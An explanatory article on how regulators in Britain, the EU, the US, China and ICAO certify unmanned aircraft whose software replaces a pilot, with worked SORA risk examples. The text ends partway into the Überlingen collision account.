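# Certifying unmanned aircraft: what must be shown beyond compliance with the Rules of the Air

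## What certification is and what it assumes about pilots

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board. Either a person on the ground flies it by radio or its own software flies it. Many small ones fly under light rules, with no approval of their design. Riskier ones, such as those meant to carry people, need certification, which is a regulator's formal finding that an aircraft, an operator or a person meets the applicable requirements. The British regulator's main policy document on the subject, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2024), divides certification into a technical check and the legal act of issuing a certificate, licence or approval. The finding covers only compliance with an agreed set of requirements. A certified aircraft may still be unfit for some of the flights its owner has in mind, so the authority can add operating restrictions.

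### Separate approvals for aircraft, operator and pilot

For flights between countries, aviation authorities approve the aircraft, the operator and the pilot separately. The manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design. It first agrees with the authority on the requirements the design has to meet (the "certification basis"), then on how it will show that the design meets each one. After the manufacturer produces the evidence, the authority closes its investigation and issues the certificate. Each aircraft of that type then needs its own certificate of airworthiness. The operator (the person or company that runs the flights) needs an operational approval. The pilot needs a licence, which depends on tests of skill and knowledge.

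Authorities can waive one of these three requirements and keep the others. An earlier edition of the British policy, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2015), required an operating permission and a qualified pilot for paid work with a drone of 20 kg or less, but no airworthiness approval. It normally required all three for a drone above 150 kg.

Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015) write in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* that an aircraft must be "safe to fly", which depends on its design, and "flown safely", which depends on procedures and operation. In crewed aviation, the type certificate covers the design, and the operator and crew are responsible for the flying.

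### Laws, standards and means of compliance

The requirements differ in legal force. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind international civil aviation, ranks highest. Its annexes contain the standards and recommended practices of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. Member states base their own law on these and file a formal "difference" where they depart from a standard. The regulator also publishes two kinds of documents that rank below the law: acceptable means of compliance, which formally set out how to comply with a regulation, and guidance material.

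The word "standard" has two meanings here. An ICAO standard binds any state that has not filed a difference. Engineers use the word for technical documents, usually written by an expert panel. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define a standard in this engineering sense as guidance on proving compliance, and add that many such standards are never used by regulators.

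Paragraph 1309 of the European airworthiness codes requires that no probable failure, or combination of failures, has unacceptable consequences. According to Patchett and colleagues, a failure with minor effects may occur at most once in a thousand flight hours, a major one once in 100,000, a hazardous one once in ten million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. No test programme lasts a billion hours, so manufacturers use industry standards: ARP 4761 for safety assessment, ARP 4754A for the development of aircraft and systems, and DO-178C for software. Following such a standard is a means of compliance, a method that the regulator accepts for showing that a design meets the requirement.

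Even this familiar paragraph is a poor fit for unmanned aircraft. It is mainly meant to keep passenger aircraft in the air or get them down safely, but Patchett and colleagues point out that the designer of an unmanned aircraft may want it to be able to crash safely.

### The Rules of the Air and the pilot in command

The Rules of the Air are aviation's traffic rules. They determine who gives way to whom, how low an aircraft may fly and when it needs clearance from air traffic control, with separate rules for flying by sight and by instruments. ICAO's version is Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, and Britain has its own version of the Standardised European Rules of the Air.

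The pilot in command is legally responsible for the safe conduct of the flight, which includes obeying the Rules of the Air but goes well beyond it. On British commercial flights, the pilot in command has the title of "commander" and particular duties towards the people and cargo on board. In *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Law Commission, which proposes law reform in England and Wales, recommends giving all the commander's responsibilities to the remote pilot of a commercial flight. It also wants "pilot" in several aviation laws to include remote pilots, so that nobody escapes a duty merely because the drafters had a person in a cockpit in mind.

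### What changes when software replaces the pilot

The manufacturer of a conventional aircraft has to prove a great deal about the machine but nothing about the person who will fly it. *Certification of a Civil UAS*, a 2011 engineering paper by Cameron, Webster and colleagues, explicitly states that this is because a suitably qualified crew is assumed to operate the aircraft.

The usual methods of safety analysis contain the same assumption. Early in a design, engineers ask whether a system might perform each of its functions at the wrong time, fail to perform it at the right time, or perform it incorrectly. Patchett and colleagues observe that this analysis does not formally include the human, so it reveals little about decisions that a pilot used to make. For crewed aircraft, authorities license the pilot who makes those decisions rather than certifying the decisions themselves.

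Removing the pilot also removes the pilot's licence, but something must still look out for other traffic, judge the weather and decide when to divert. Cameron and colleagues divided the unmanned aircraft into two parts. The "platform" is everything that would be there with a crew aboard, and existing rules can cover it. The "complex flight control system" is the hardware and software that does the pilot's job. They expected it to need its own certification rules, which nobody had yet published. This led to a standoff in which manufacturers wanted standards to design against, while regulators wanted a prototype to examine. Patchett and colleagues were still describing the same impasse in 2015.

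Cameron and colleagues proposed mapping what a human pilot does before, during and after a flight, and then showing that the software behaves the same way, starting with the Rules of the Air. They judged the full task too large for their project and covered only components for sensing and avoiding other aircraft.

It is also harder than swapping one set of tests for another. A licensing examiner tests some abilities and takes others for granted because the candidate is an adult human. Fisher and colleagues stress that everyone assumes a trained pilot will behave professionally, but no system requirement spells out what that means, so the behaviour that software should show in the pilot's place is also under-specified. They propose deriving requirements for the software from both what pilot licensing assesses and what it leaves unassessed. Until someone does this, there is no complete requirement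 to verify the software against.

### Remote piloting, supervision and autonomy

How much of the pilot's work the aircraft does depends on how it is controlled. In manual remote piloting, as Patchett and colleagues describe it, an operator on the ground makes all the key decisions over a fast and reliable radio link. In supervised operation, an onboard autopilot flies the aircraft under human direction but doesn't give the human constant feedback. In autonomous operation, the operator sets high-level objectives and the software makes most of the significant decisions.

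British law draws a single line between autonomous and remotely piloted flight. Under UK Regulation 2019/947, whose definition the Law Commission (2024) adopted for its consultation, an operation is autonomous when the aircraft operates without a remote pilot being able to intervene. An aircraft that an engineer would call autonomous may therefore be remotely piloted in law. A person who watches an aircraft fly itself for six hours and touches nothing is still its remote pilot, provided they could have changed its course at any time. Some respondents to the consultation envisaged a new role of "flight supervisor", overseeing many aircraft at once. The Law Commission saw no need for it, because a supervisor who can override the system already counts as a remote pilot.

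The Civil Aviation Authority added to the confusion over autonomy in 2024. It started from the dictionary definition, freedom from external control or influence, and concluded that no unmanned aircraft system yet qualified, because every system had to be deterministic, meaning that the same data must always produce the same response. By that reasoning, a program could fly an aircraft with nobody able to stop it and still not be autonomous if it was predictable. The legal definition is more useful to a certifier because it depends on whether a human is available to catch the software's mistakes.

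Remotely piloted aircraft also face this problem, because the radio link can fail ("lost link"), and then nobody can intervene. Cameron and colleagues expect the aircraft then to make the same rational decisions that a pilot on board would make. So even an aircraft with a remote pilot needs some certified substitute for the pilot's judgement. The Law Commission found that the British regulation does not address switching between remotely piloted and autonomous phases of a flight, and that industry and regulators had hardly discussed the matter.

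### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues sort what an autonomous system does into three layers:

- **Reactions.** Low-level feedback control, in which the system responds to its surroundings from moment to moment. In an aircraft this is the autopilot.
- **Rules.** Decisions that follow explicit descriptions of required behaviour. The Rules of the Air are the example for aircraft.
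- **Principles.** Reasoning for situations that the rules did not anticipate, or in which it may be right to break them. This layer has no prescribed behaviour, only general principles, often with priorities between them. The human counterpart is airmanship, the sound practice and judgement of a competent pilot beyond what the rules prescribe.

One of their examples shows the difference between rules and principles. An unmanned aircraft is about to crash near an unpopulated area surrounded by a geofence (a digital boundary that it must not cross). Software that only follows rules stays outside the boundary and comes down among people. A competent remote pilot tells air traffic control that the aircraft will cross the boundary, then crosses it.

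The layers are kinds of decision, and a designer need not build them as three pieces of software. But separating high-level decisions from low-level control helps the certifier, because different verification methods suit each. It also lets an analyst examine why the system chose an action, if the decision-making program represents its goals and beliefs explicitly. Fisher and colleagues give the example of two speeding cars that look the same from outside, though one has the wrong speed limit in memory and the other has judged speeding the only way to avoid an accident.

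Formal proof has made the most progress on the rules. Fisher was among the researchers who had earlier used model checking, an automated search through every state a program can reach, to show that a decision-making program obeyed a subset of the Rules of the Air. Fisher and colleagues call this kind of analysis "necessary, though not sufficient" for broader confidence in autonomous air systems. They ran no experiment to test this, but argue that human pilots also have airmanship and the experience to cope with unexpected and anomalous situations, which a proof about the rules doesn't cover. The argument looks sound, and it would apply equally to a flawless proof covering all the Rules of the Air, because the rules don't include these abilities.

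It is much less clear what would be sufficient. In 2020 they could cite one initial attempt to verify an unmanned aircraft's decisions in unexpected situations, which relied on a simple ethical ranking of outcomes. They knew of no proposals for testing a principles layer.

An authority can also move the boundary between rules and principles by writing down what to do in some emergency, so that the rules cover it. Fisher and colleagues treat a jammed robot vacuum cleaner as an ordinary case, which a "switch off" rule can handle. Regulators could likewise write more rules for aircraft and leave less to the principles layer, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of switching off, and nobody can list every emergency in advance.

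### The British guideline and its successor

Around 2011, British policy set three requirements for unmanned aircraft, which Cameron and colleagues describe under the headings of safety, equivalence and transparency. The aircraft had to be no less safe than a manned one, be able to comply with existing aviation rules, and fit in with other airspace users and existing air traffic control without needing special or additional services.

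Manned aviation was the standard of comparison throughout, but it is an imprecise standard for judging decisions. Certification flights use highly trained test pilots, and Patchett and colleagues note that their decision-making may not be representative of an ordinary pilot's on a given day.

In 2015 the Civil Aviation Authority required unmanned aircraft to meet "at least the same safety and operational standards as manned aircraft". The 2024 edition repeats those words but limits the comparison to manned aircraft on the same type of operation in the same airspace. The amount of proof the regulator wants has changed more. The 2015 edition began a move away from classifying aircraft by weight, and by 2024 the Civil Aviation Authority was looking chiefly at the operation and its risk to third parties, on the reasoning that with nobody aboard, the harm from an accident depends on where it happens.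 Riskier operations require more proof, and certification to the safety targets of manned aviation is for those at the higher-risk end.

Equivalence also still applies, at least for avoiding collisions, where unmanned aircraft must be able to follow the rules that bind manned aircraft in the same class of airspace. Transparency has weakened. The Civil Aviation Authority suggested in 2024 that systems for detecting and avoiding other aircraft could arrive sooner in "cooperative" airspace, where every aircraft has to make itself electronically visible. The Law Commission recommends legal reform to allow traffic management services for unmanned aircraft. Both ideas adapt the airspace to unmanned aircraft, which is roughly what the old guideline was meant to avoid. Regulation is now moving towards routine use. *UK Airspace Concept of Operations Aims to Move BVLOS Drones From Trials* (McNabb,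 2026) reports that the regulator published a plan in July 2026 under which drone flights beyond the pilot's sight would move from one-off approvals to integrated commercial operations.

A manufacturer who wants to certify software that replaces the pilot still has little guidance on the requirements to meet. The 2024 policy, which the Civil Aviation Authority lists on its website as current, states that detailed principles for certifying autonomous systems "have not been developed yet". The Law Commission found in May 2026 that Britain had no certification specifications for unmanned aircraft. The law refers instead to the "applicable" requirements of three existing airworthiness regulations, and nobody has made clear which requirements those are. New international airworthiness standards, which the Law Commission expected to apply from 26 November 2026, deal with remotely piloted aircraft.

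## Finding the certification regime that applies

Four facts about a flight determine most of what the aircraft's owner must prove: how large and fast the aircraft is, where it flies, how many people are underneath, and whether anyone is on board. They come before any question about the software because they determine whether an authority will examine the design at all. With no pilot on board, a delivery drone that weighs 20 kg with its parcel can probably fly without a type certificate, a cargo aeroplane of about four tonnes probably can't, and a two-seat air taxi needs one in China, Europe, Britain and the United States.

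### Flights between countries

Article 8 of the Chicago Convention is the oldest rule still in force on unmanned aircraft. It prohibits flying an aircraft without a pilot over a state's territory unless that state gives special authorisation, and it requires every state to ensure that such flights do not endanger other civil aircraft. The drafters took the authorisation requirement from a 1929 amendment to the Paris Convention. ICAO applies the article to all unmanned aircraft, whether a person flies them by radio or they fly themselves, and confirms this in the foreword to its newest standards, which the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025) reproduces for local operators.

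Those standards, Annex 6 Part IV, became applicable on 26 November 2026, along with new airworthiness standards, which Freight News reported as the international basis for type certificates for remotely piloted aircraft. With the earlier licensing rules, the two sets complete the standards for the three approvals ICAO requires for international flight. The state of registry issues the certificate of airworthiness, and the state where the operator has its main place of business issues the operator certificate and the remote pilot's licence.

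Part IV applies only to ICAO's certified category, which covers flights risky enough that states regulate them like manned aviation. ICAO wrote Part IV largely for flights under instrument rules. Small drones can still cross a border under the national rules of each state involved. The standards do not yet support flights with people on board, although the table of contents includes a heading for cabin crew seats.

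The standards don't cover autonomous operation either. They apply to aircraft flown from a remote station, with a remote pilot-in-command responsible for the safe conduct of the flight. ICAO's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS) Concept of Operations for International IFR Operations* (2017) had already excluded fully autonomous aircraft from its scope. A working paper for ICAO's expert panel, ICAO (2017), warned that the definitions then in use had inadvertently put lost link outside the panel's remit too, because nobody can intervene in that situation, just as in autonomous flight. The finished standards define a lost-link state, so they still cover a remotely piloted aircraft that temporarily has to fly itself.

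An aircraft meant to fly with no remote pilot is covered only by Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, which requires its operator to get special authorisation from each state on the route. There is no common standard for what the operator must show those states. ICAO's Legal Committee confirmed in October 2026 that the organisation still has work to do on how the Convention applies to aircraft with no pilot on board, according to ATC News' *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026). ICAO is also still finalising provisions for remotely piloted aircraft, including those on detect and avoid, air traffic management and procedures for the radio link, according to Unmanned Airspace.

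### The United States

Most commercial drone pilots in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations. Part 107 dates from 2016 and covers aircraft of up to 55 lb (25 kg), according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight*. Under it, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the pilot but not the drone, which needs no airworthiness certificate. The pilot must pass a knowledge test and then keep the drone in sight, normally below 400 ft.

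The FAA can waive the requirement to keep the drone in sight, but not for a company that carries other people's goods for payment. Delivery companies have therefore needed an air carrier certificate, plus either a type certificate or an exemption from airworthiness certification. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the industry's trade association, AUVSI, calls the arrangements for flying beyond the pilot's sight a patchwork of waivers and exemptions. The FAA was still adding to this patchwork in November 2026, when it authorised one model, the Skyways V2, to fly from a Shell site in Louisiana to a platform in the Gulf, according to Comoglio (2026) in *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*.

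A manufacturer can also seek a type certificate under 14 CFR 21.17(b) for a "special class" of aircraft, meaning one that doesn't fit the ordinary airworthiness codes for aeroplanes, helicopters and other familiar types. The FAA selects suitable requirements from those codes or writes new criteria that provide an equivalent level of safety, so the certification basis is specific to one model.

In 2022 the Matternet M2 became the first delivery drone to obtain a type certificate this way. Much of the evidence came from "durability and reliability" testing. The company had to fly the drone throughout its intended operating conditions without any failure that caused a loss of control, a departure from the planned area or an emergency landing in the wrong place. Testing outcomes in this way suits a small drone that makes the same kind of trip thousands of times. It provides weaker evidence about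 software that has to handle rare situations, because the test flights may never include any.

Part 108 would replace the patchwork for low-altitude flights beyond the pilot's sight, but it is not yet law. The FAA proposed it on 7 August 2025 in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), and Congress had allowed 16 months from then for a final rule. The FAA missed the resulting deadline of 7 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). On 8 December the rule was still under review at the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, where it had been since 10 July. The final text may differ from the proposal, most likely on right of way, where the FAA reopened public comment in January 2026.

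The proposal has two kinds of authorisation, which FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* summarises:

- **Permits** are for lower-risk operations with limits on fleet size, weight and scope. The FAA could issue them quickly. A package delivery company could have up to 100 aircraft of no more than 55 lb each.
- **Certificates** are for larger fleets and for heavier or faster aircraft. The FAA would review the operation thoroughly first and supervise it more closely afterwards, and the operator would need a safety management system and a training programme.

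In both cases the operator would need FAA approval for the area, adequate radio coverage and a procedure for lost communications. Flights would stay at or below 400 ft, and aircraft could weigh up to 1,320 lb (about 600 kg) including their load. The FAA would sort flights over people into five categories by population density, with more restrictions as density increases, and would ban flights over large open-air gatherings. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) notes that the aircraft could not carry people.

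For manufacturers, the bigger change is in airworthiness. A Part 108 drone would not have a traditional airworthiness certificate. Industry bodies would write consensus standards, the manufacturer would develop and test its aircraft against them, and the FAA would accept the aircraft as airworthy on that basis. This should be much cheaper than type certification. It would also move much of the technical judgement from FAA engineers examining one design to the committee that writes the standard, so the FAA's acceptance would be about as reliable as the standard. If no committee has written a good standard for decision-making software, a certifier will learn little about that software from the manufacturer's declaration of compliance.

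### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law uses the three categories that ICAO suggests to states.

The **open** category requires no advance approval. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within the pilot's sight and normally fly no higher than 120 m.

In the **specific** category, the national authority approves the operation based on a risk assessment and any further evidence the assessment shows to be necessary.

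In the **certified** category, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves the design with a type certificate, the national authority certifies the operator, and any remote pilot needs a licence. A flight always belongs in this category if it carries people, carries dangerous goods that could seriously endanger bystanders in a crash, or uses an aircraft 3 m or more across over a crowd. The authority can also put a flight in this category if it concludes that only certification would control the risk.

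Autonomous operation is possible in the specific and certified categories but not in the open one.

The usual risk assessment for the specific category is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It comes from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts common rules for unmanned aircraft. EASA adopted version 2.5 as an acceptable means of compliance in *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) but kept its version 2.0 material in force, so an applicant should ask the national authority which version it expects. EASA says version 2.5 requires less evidence for most low-risk flights within the pilot's sight and leaves national authorities less room to interpret it differently.

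Britain kept the EU categories when it left the Union and now maintains its own version of the method, UK SORA. The Civil Aviation Authority has accepted UK SORA as a means of compliance since 23 April 2025, as announced in sUAS News' *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025). An EU authorisation isn't valid in Britain, nor a British one in the EU, but the reasoning behind the two methods is nearly the same, so much of the evidence should carry over.

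### SORA for a 20 kg delivery drone

SORA aims at no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Roughly, the expected number of deaths per hour is

rate of losing control × people per square metre × area that a crash would hit.

The method first scores the size of the aircraft and the number of people who live in an area, such as a suburb, because the operator can do little to change either. It then works out the maximum rate at which the operator may lose control of the flight.

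Suppose the drone is 2.5 m across, has a top speed of 30 m/s, and flies at 100 m, out of its pilot's sight, from a depot to a suburb with up to 3,000 people per square kilometre. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets out the method as adopted in the EU. The first table gives the ground risk class. The drone must be within both the size and speed limits of its column, and the row depends on the most densely populated part of the area where it might come down.

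| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s | Up to 20 m and 120 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The drone is in class 6. Multiplying the number of people by ten adds one point because the scale is logarithmic. The 20 kg does not appear in the table.

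The operator can lower the class by reducing the harm from a crash. Shelter lowers it by one point if most people will be under roofs that the drone would not go through, which is plausible at this weight. A parachute lowers it by another point if the supporting evidence is reasonable, or by two if the evidence is very strong. With shelter and a parachute backed by reasonable evidence, the class falls from 6 to 4.

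The operator next rates the chance of meeting another aircraft, from ARC-a (almost none, for example in airspace reserved for the drone) to ARC-d (busy controlled airspace). Below 500 ft in uncontrolled airspace, the class is ARC-b over countryside and ARC-c over a populated area. EASA's annex ties "populated" to the definition of a congested area in the rules for manned operations, which includes areas in substantial residential use, so the suburb is ARC-c. An operator with evidence that local traffic is unusually sparse can argue for ARC-b.

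A second table combines the two scores into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI:

| Final ground risk class | ARC-a | ARC-b | ARC-c | ARC-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Above class 7 the operation belongs in the certified category.

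With no mitigation, the drone (class 6, ARC-c) needs SAIL V. Shelter and the parachute lower this to IV. A better parachute would not lower it further, because every level in the ARC-c column is IV or higher. To go lower, the operator has to reduce the air risk. If the authority accepts ARC-b, the level falls to III.

Each higher level cuts the permitted rate of losing control of the flight by a factor of ten, from about once in 1,000 hours at SAIL III to once in 10,000 at IV and once in 100,000 at V. If the true rate is λ per hour, the chance of flying n hours with no loss of control is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So an operator who wants 95% confidence from test flights alone needs around 3,000 hours without a loss of control for SAIL III, 30,000 for IV and 300,000 for V. Ten drones each flying eight hours a day would take about five weeks, a year and ten years respectively.

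Test hours are only part of the evidence. SORA 2.5 has 17 safety objectives, covering matters such as operator competence, crew training and design reliability, and the proof required for each rises with the SAIL. For the objective on system safety and reliability, the requirement is low at SAIL III, medium at IV and high at V. Applicants can often meet a low requirement with their own declaration, while a high one needs independent checking. The operator must also show that the drone will not stray into neighbouring areas where a crash would be worse, and that it can deal with other traffic to a standard set by the air risk.

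The level also determines who reviews the design. At SAIL V or VI, EASA expects a type certificate. At SAIL IV, it carries out a more limited design verification, and at SAIL III, the authority can usually accept evidence from the manufacturer. A parachute and a good survey of local traffic can therefore lower the level enough that this drone doesn't need a type certificate.

Unmanned Airspace reports that SORA 2.5 requires population density maps and that EASA helped to develop a set. The maps will matter in borderline cases, because a route over an area with 4,900 people per square kilometre scores one point less than a route over an area with 5,100.

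In the United States, the same drone is light enough for Part 107, but that rule doesn't allow paid deliveries beyond the pilot's line of sight. Until Part 108 is final, the operator must get an exemption or a type certificate. After that, a permit would probably be enough.

### A cargo aeroplane of about four tonnes

The Cessna 208 Caravan is a typical candidate for conversion to unmanned cargo flights. It has a wingspan of about 16 m and cruises at a little over 90 m/s, which puts it in the last column of the ground risk table. Over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre it is in class 6, and over villages with fewer than 500 it is in class 7. If the route crosses even one suburb, it is in class 8, which is outside the specific category.

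The detour around the suburb wouldn't help much. A useful cargo flight climbs into controlled airspace, which is ARC-d, and every entry in the ARC-d column is SAIL VI. That level allows one loss of control per million hours, which would take three million trouble-free hours of test flying to show. The owner might as well plan for a type certificate from the start.

In the United States, the aeroplane is several times too heavy for Part 108. Its design already has a type certificate, however, so a company can apply for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing design. Reliable Robotics is taking this route with an automation system for the Caravan, and in 2023 the FAA accepted its certification plan, which keeps a remote pilot. American operating rules require a pilot in command, so an operator that wanted to fly without one would need relief from those rules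 as well as approval of the design.

ICAO's new standards also fit this kind of aircraft best. They allow it to fly between countries under instrument rules if it has a licensed remote pilot, a certified design and a certified operator. Over the high seas, ICAO's Rules of the Air apply without exception, so no state can exempt the aircraft there from a rule that its software cannot follow.

### A passenger air taxi

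Carrying passengers rules out most of the lighter routes. ICAO's Part IV doesn't support the flight, Part 108 would prohibit it, and EU law puts it in the certified category whatever the risk assessment shows. Britain does the same, but the Law Commission found that it has no certification specifications for unmanned aircraft. In the United States, the design could be certified under 21.17(b), which the FAA already uses for air taxis with a pilot on board, but the flight would still need a pilot in command.

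China has gone furthest in certifying unmanned aircraft. Chinese law requires airworthiness approval for civil unmanned aircraft above 25 kg, and on 13 October 2023 the Civil Aviation Administration of China issued a type certificate for the EHang EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with 16 propellers and no controls for its passengers. No existing airworthiness code suited the aircraft, so in 2022 the regulator published special conditions for this model alone, much as the FAA does for a special class. EHang then had to show compliance through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. The company says it made more than 40,000 trial flights in total.

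Commercial passenger flights required further approvals after the type certificate. A certificate of airworthiness for an individual aircraft followed in December 2023 and a production certificate in April 2024. Two operators, one of them an EHang subsidiary, received the certificates they needed for commercial passenger flights only in March 2025. The flights were to begin with short sightseeing trips.

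According to EHang, the EH216-S flies planned routes monitored by a command centre on the ground, whose staff can intervene. Under the British definition, those staff would be remote pilots and the flight would not be autonomous. The Chinese regulator accepted that the aircraft can carry people safely under this arrangement, but it did not have to decide whether the software could cope with nobody available to correct it. The certificate is therefore not proof that an authority has certified a machine in place of a pilot. It also does not oblige other countries to admit the aircraft, since Article 8 lets each state refuse.

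### Matching a pilot or meeting a risk target

An authority can require an unmanned aircraft to do what a competent pilot would do, or it can set a limit on harm and let the applicant choose how to stay within it. ICAO uses both approaches. Remotely piloted aircraft that share airspace with manned traffic have to meet the same requirements as that traffic, and they "act like and are treated like manned aircraft". States can accommodate others, according to the risk they pose, by keeping them away from manned traffic. SORA and Part 108 rely mainly on limiting harm. The Part 108 proposal would not even require the people who run the flights to hold a pilot certificate.

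The best argument for making unmanned aircraft behave as a pilot would is that controllers and other pilots rely on it. When controllers give an instruction, or pilots see an aircraft converging, they act on what they expect that aircraft to do next. An unmanned aircraft that is hard to predict could make others less safe even if its own accident record is excellent. ICAO's 2017 concept of operations accordingly assumes that unmanned aircraft will follow the procedures for manned ones as closely as practicable, and that their flights must not impair the safety or efficiency of manned aviation.

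A human standard also covers things that nobody thought to include in a risk model. SORA multiplies a failure rate by a number of people, which works well for motors and batteries because they fail more or less at random. But software that misjudges a certain kind of emergency may misjudge it every time, so its error rate depends on how often that emergency occurs, which may be unknown for a new kind of operation.

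On the other hand, the people under the route care about the risk of being hit, not whether the aircraft resembles a pilot. In the SORA example, shelter, a parachute and quiet airspace relaxed the permitted rate of losing control from once in 100,000 hours to once in 1,000, with no improvement in the software. An authority that insisted on pilot-like judgement would have kept the drone on the ground, or made its owner pay for abilities that hardly reduce the danger. Pilots also vary and get tired, and a requirement to match them gives a designer no numerical target. A risk target can also be stricter than a requirement to match pilots, because an authority can ask for better than human performance over a city.

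For the delivery drone, the risk target seems clearly better. A crash can do only limited harm, physical measures limit it further, and a fleet can collect enough flying hours to test whether it meets the target. The argument gets weaker as the aircraft gets bigger. A parachute would do little to protect people under a four-tonne aeroplane, and no one will fly three million test hours before certification. The authority has to look instead at how the system behaves in the situations it is likely to meet, and the best available guide to those is what a pilot has to handle on ordinary and bad flights. So even under a regime that doesn't require the system to match a pilot, the certifier of a large unmanned aircraft needs a list of the pilot's duties.

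## Listing the duties that the Rules of the Air leave to the pilot

A certifier can start a list of the pilot's duties with the Rules of the Air, since every pilot must obey them and a computer can check at least some of them. The list would be too short if it ended there, because the rules allow the pilot to break them in some circumstances and, in many others, leave the pilot to work out what they require.

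### Permission to break the rules

The European Union's version of the rules (2012) allows the pilot in command to depart from them where this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". ICAO's Annex 2 contains the same clause, and Britain kept it in the UK CAA's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities* after leaving the Union.

The American version is narrower. *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations, allows the pilot to deviate only in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, and only as far as the emergency demands. The FAA can then ask for a written report. A pilot who has departed from an air traffic control clearance must also tell the controller as soon as possible and get an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015). Software that takes over these duties would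 have to explain a justified deviation as well as make it.

*Part 10 Prohibited behaviour, directives, rules, powers and penalties* of the British Air Navigation Order makes it lawful to depart from the Rules of the Air to avoid immediate danger. An operating rule for specialised flying, the UK CAA's *SPO.GEN.107 Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority*, comes closer to imposing a duty. In an emergency that needs an immediate decision, the pilot "shall" take any action he or she considers necessary, and may deviate from rules and procedures to do so.

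These clauses make it hard to prove that software obeys the law. Suppose engineers prove that an aircraft never leaves its assigned altitude without a clearance. That property is stricter than the law, and an aircraft would satisfy it even if it held its altitude until it hit another aircraft. The engineers can add "unless leaving is necessary for safety", but then someone has to define "necessary" in terms the aircraft can measure. Too narrow a definition would keep the aircraft at its altitude in emergencies where a pilot would have left it, while too broad a definition would let the software ignore controllers whenever it calculated that doing so was less risky.

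The same difficulty appears in the collision rules. When two aircraft converge at about the same level, the one that has the other on its right must give way, and the one with right of way must keep its heading and speed. Another European rule adds that nothing relieves a pilot of the responsibility to take whatever action "will best avert collision". So if the aircraft on the left fails to turn, the pilot with right of way must at some point move out of the way. The rules do not specify the distance or time before collision at which the pilot must do this. A pilot who moves too early may turn into the path of an aircraft that was about to give way.

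### Terms that need judgement

A programmer could encode some of the European rules almost as written. An aircraft is overtaking if it approaches another from behind within 70 degrees of the other's centreline. Civil aircraft in formation must stay within 1 km of their leader horizontally and 30 m vertically. But much of the text relies on phrases that are not defined numerically, such as "danger of collision", "well clear" and "undue hazard".

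Webster, Cameron and colleagues encountered this problem in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, when they translated British rules into properties for a model checker. One rule prohibited flying so close to another aircraft as to create a danger of collision. They had to choose some number, and openly assumed that 500 ft, the figure in the rule on low flying, would be a safe distance. The resulting proof establishes that the aircraft keeps 500 ft away, but not that this distance avoids a danger of collision.

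The size of the difference depends on speed. Two airliners that collided over southern Germany in 2002 were closing at roughly 1,200 ft per second, based on the ranges in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigator. At that rate, they closed 500 ft in less than half a second. The collision warning system on those aircraft used time rather than distance, and gave its first alert between 20 and 48 seconds before a possible collision.

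The rule on minimum heights is even harder to encode. Over a town, an aircraft must fly high enough to make an emergency landing without "undue hazard" to people or property on the ground. Before a program could apply this rule, someone would have to decide how much hazard is undue. The program would also need data on how far the aircraft can glide, where the open spaces are, and who is likely to be in them at the time, since a park that is empty on a Tuesday morning may be full on Saturday afternoon.

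Regulators can replace such phrases with numbers, and will have to replace some of them for aircraft without pilots. Whoever chooses the number then makes the judgement instead of the pilot. A certifier should therefore ask who chose each threshold, and for what speeds and kinds of traffic, because proving that the software complies with a threshold does not show that the threshold is sensible.

### Work that the rules leave out

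The European rules require the pilot to become familiar before a flight with "all available information appropriate to the intended operation". This includes weather reports, fuel requirements and an alternative if the flight can't go as planned. The rules do not cover how to weigh a doubtful forecast against a full fuel tank, how to land in a crosswind, or which airfield to choose when an engine starts running roughly.

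Some of these duties appear in other legal texts. The UK CAA operating rule, for instance, requires pilots to report weather that might endanger other aircraft. More are in flight manuals and airline procedures. The rest come from training and experience, and may not be written down anywhere.

### The Überlingen collision

Even a pilot who wants only to follow instructions may receive two that conflict. Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 ft near Überlingen, on the German side of Lake Constance. One controller, at the control centre in Zurich, was responsible for both. He was working alone while his colleague rested, which management had tolerated for years.

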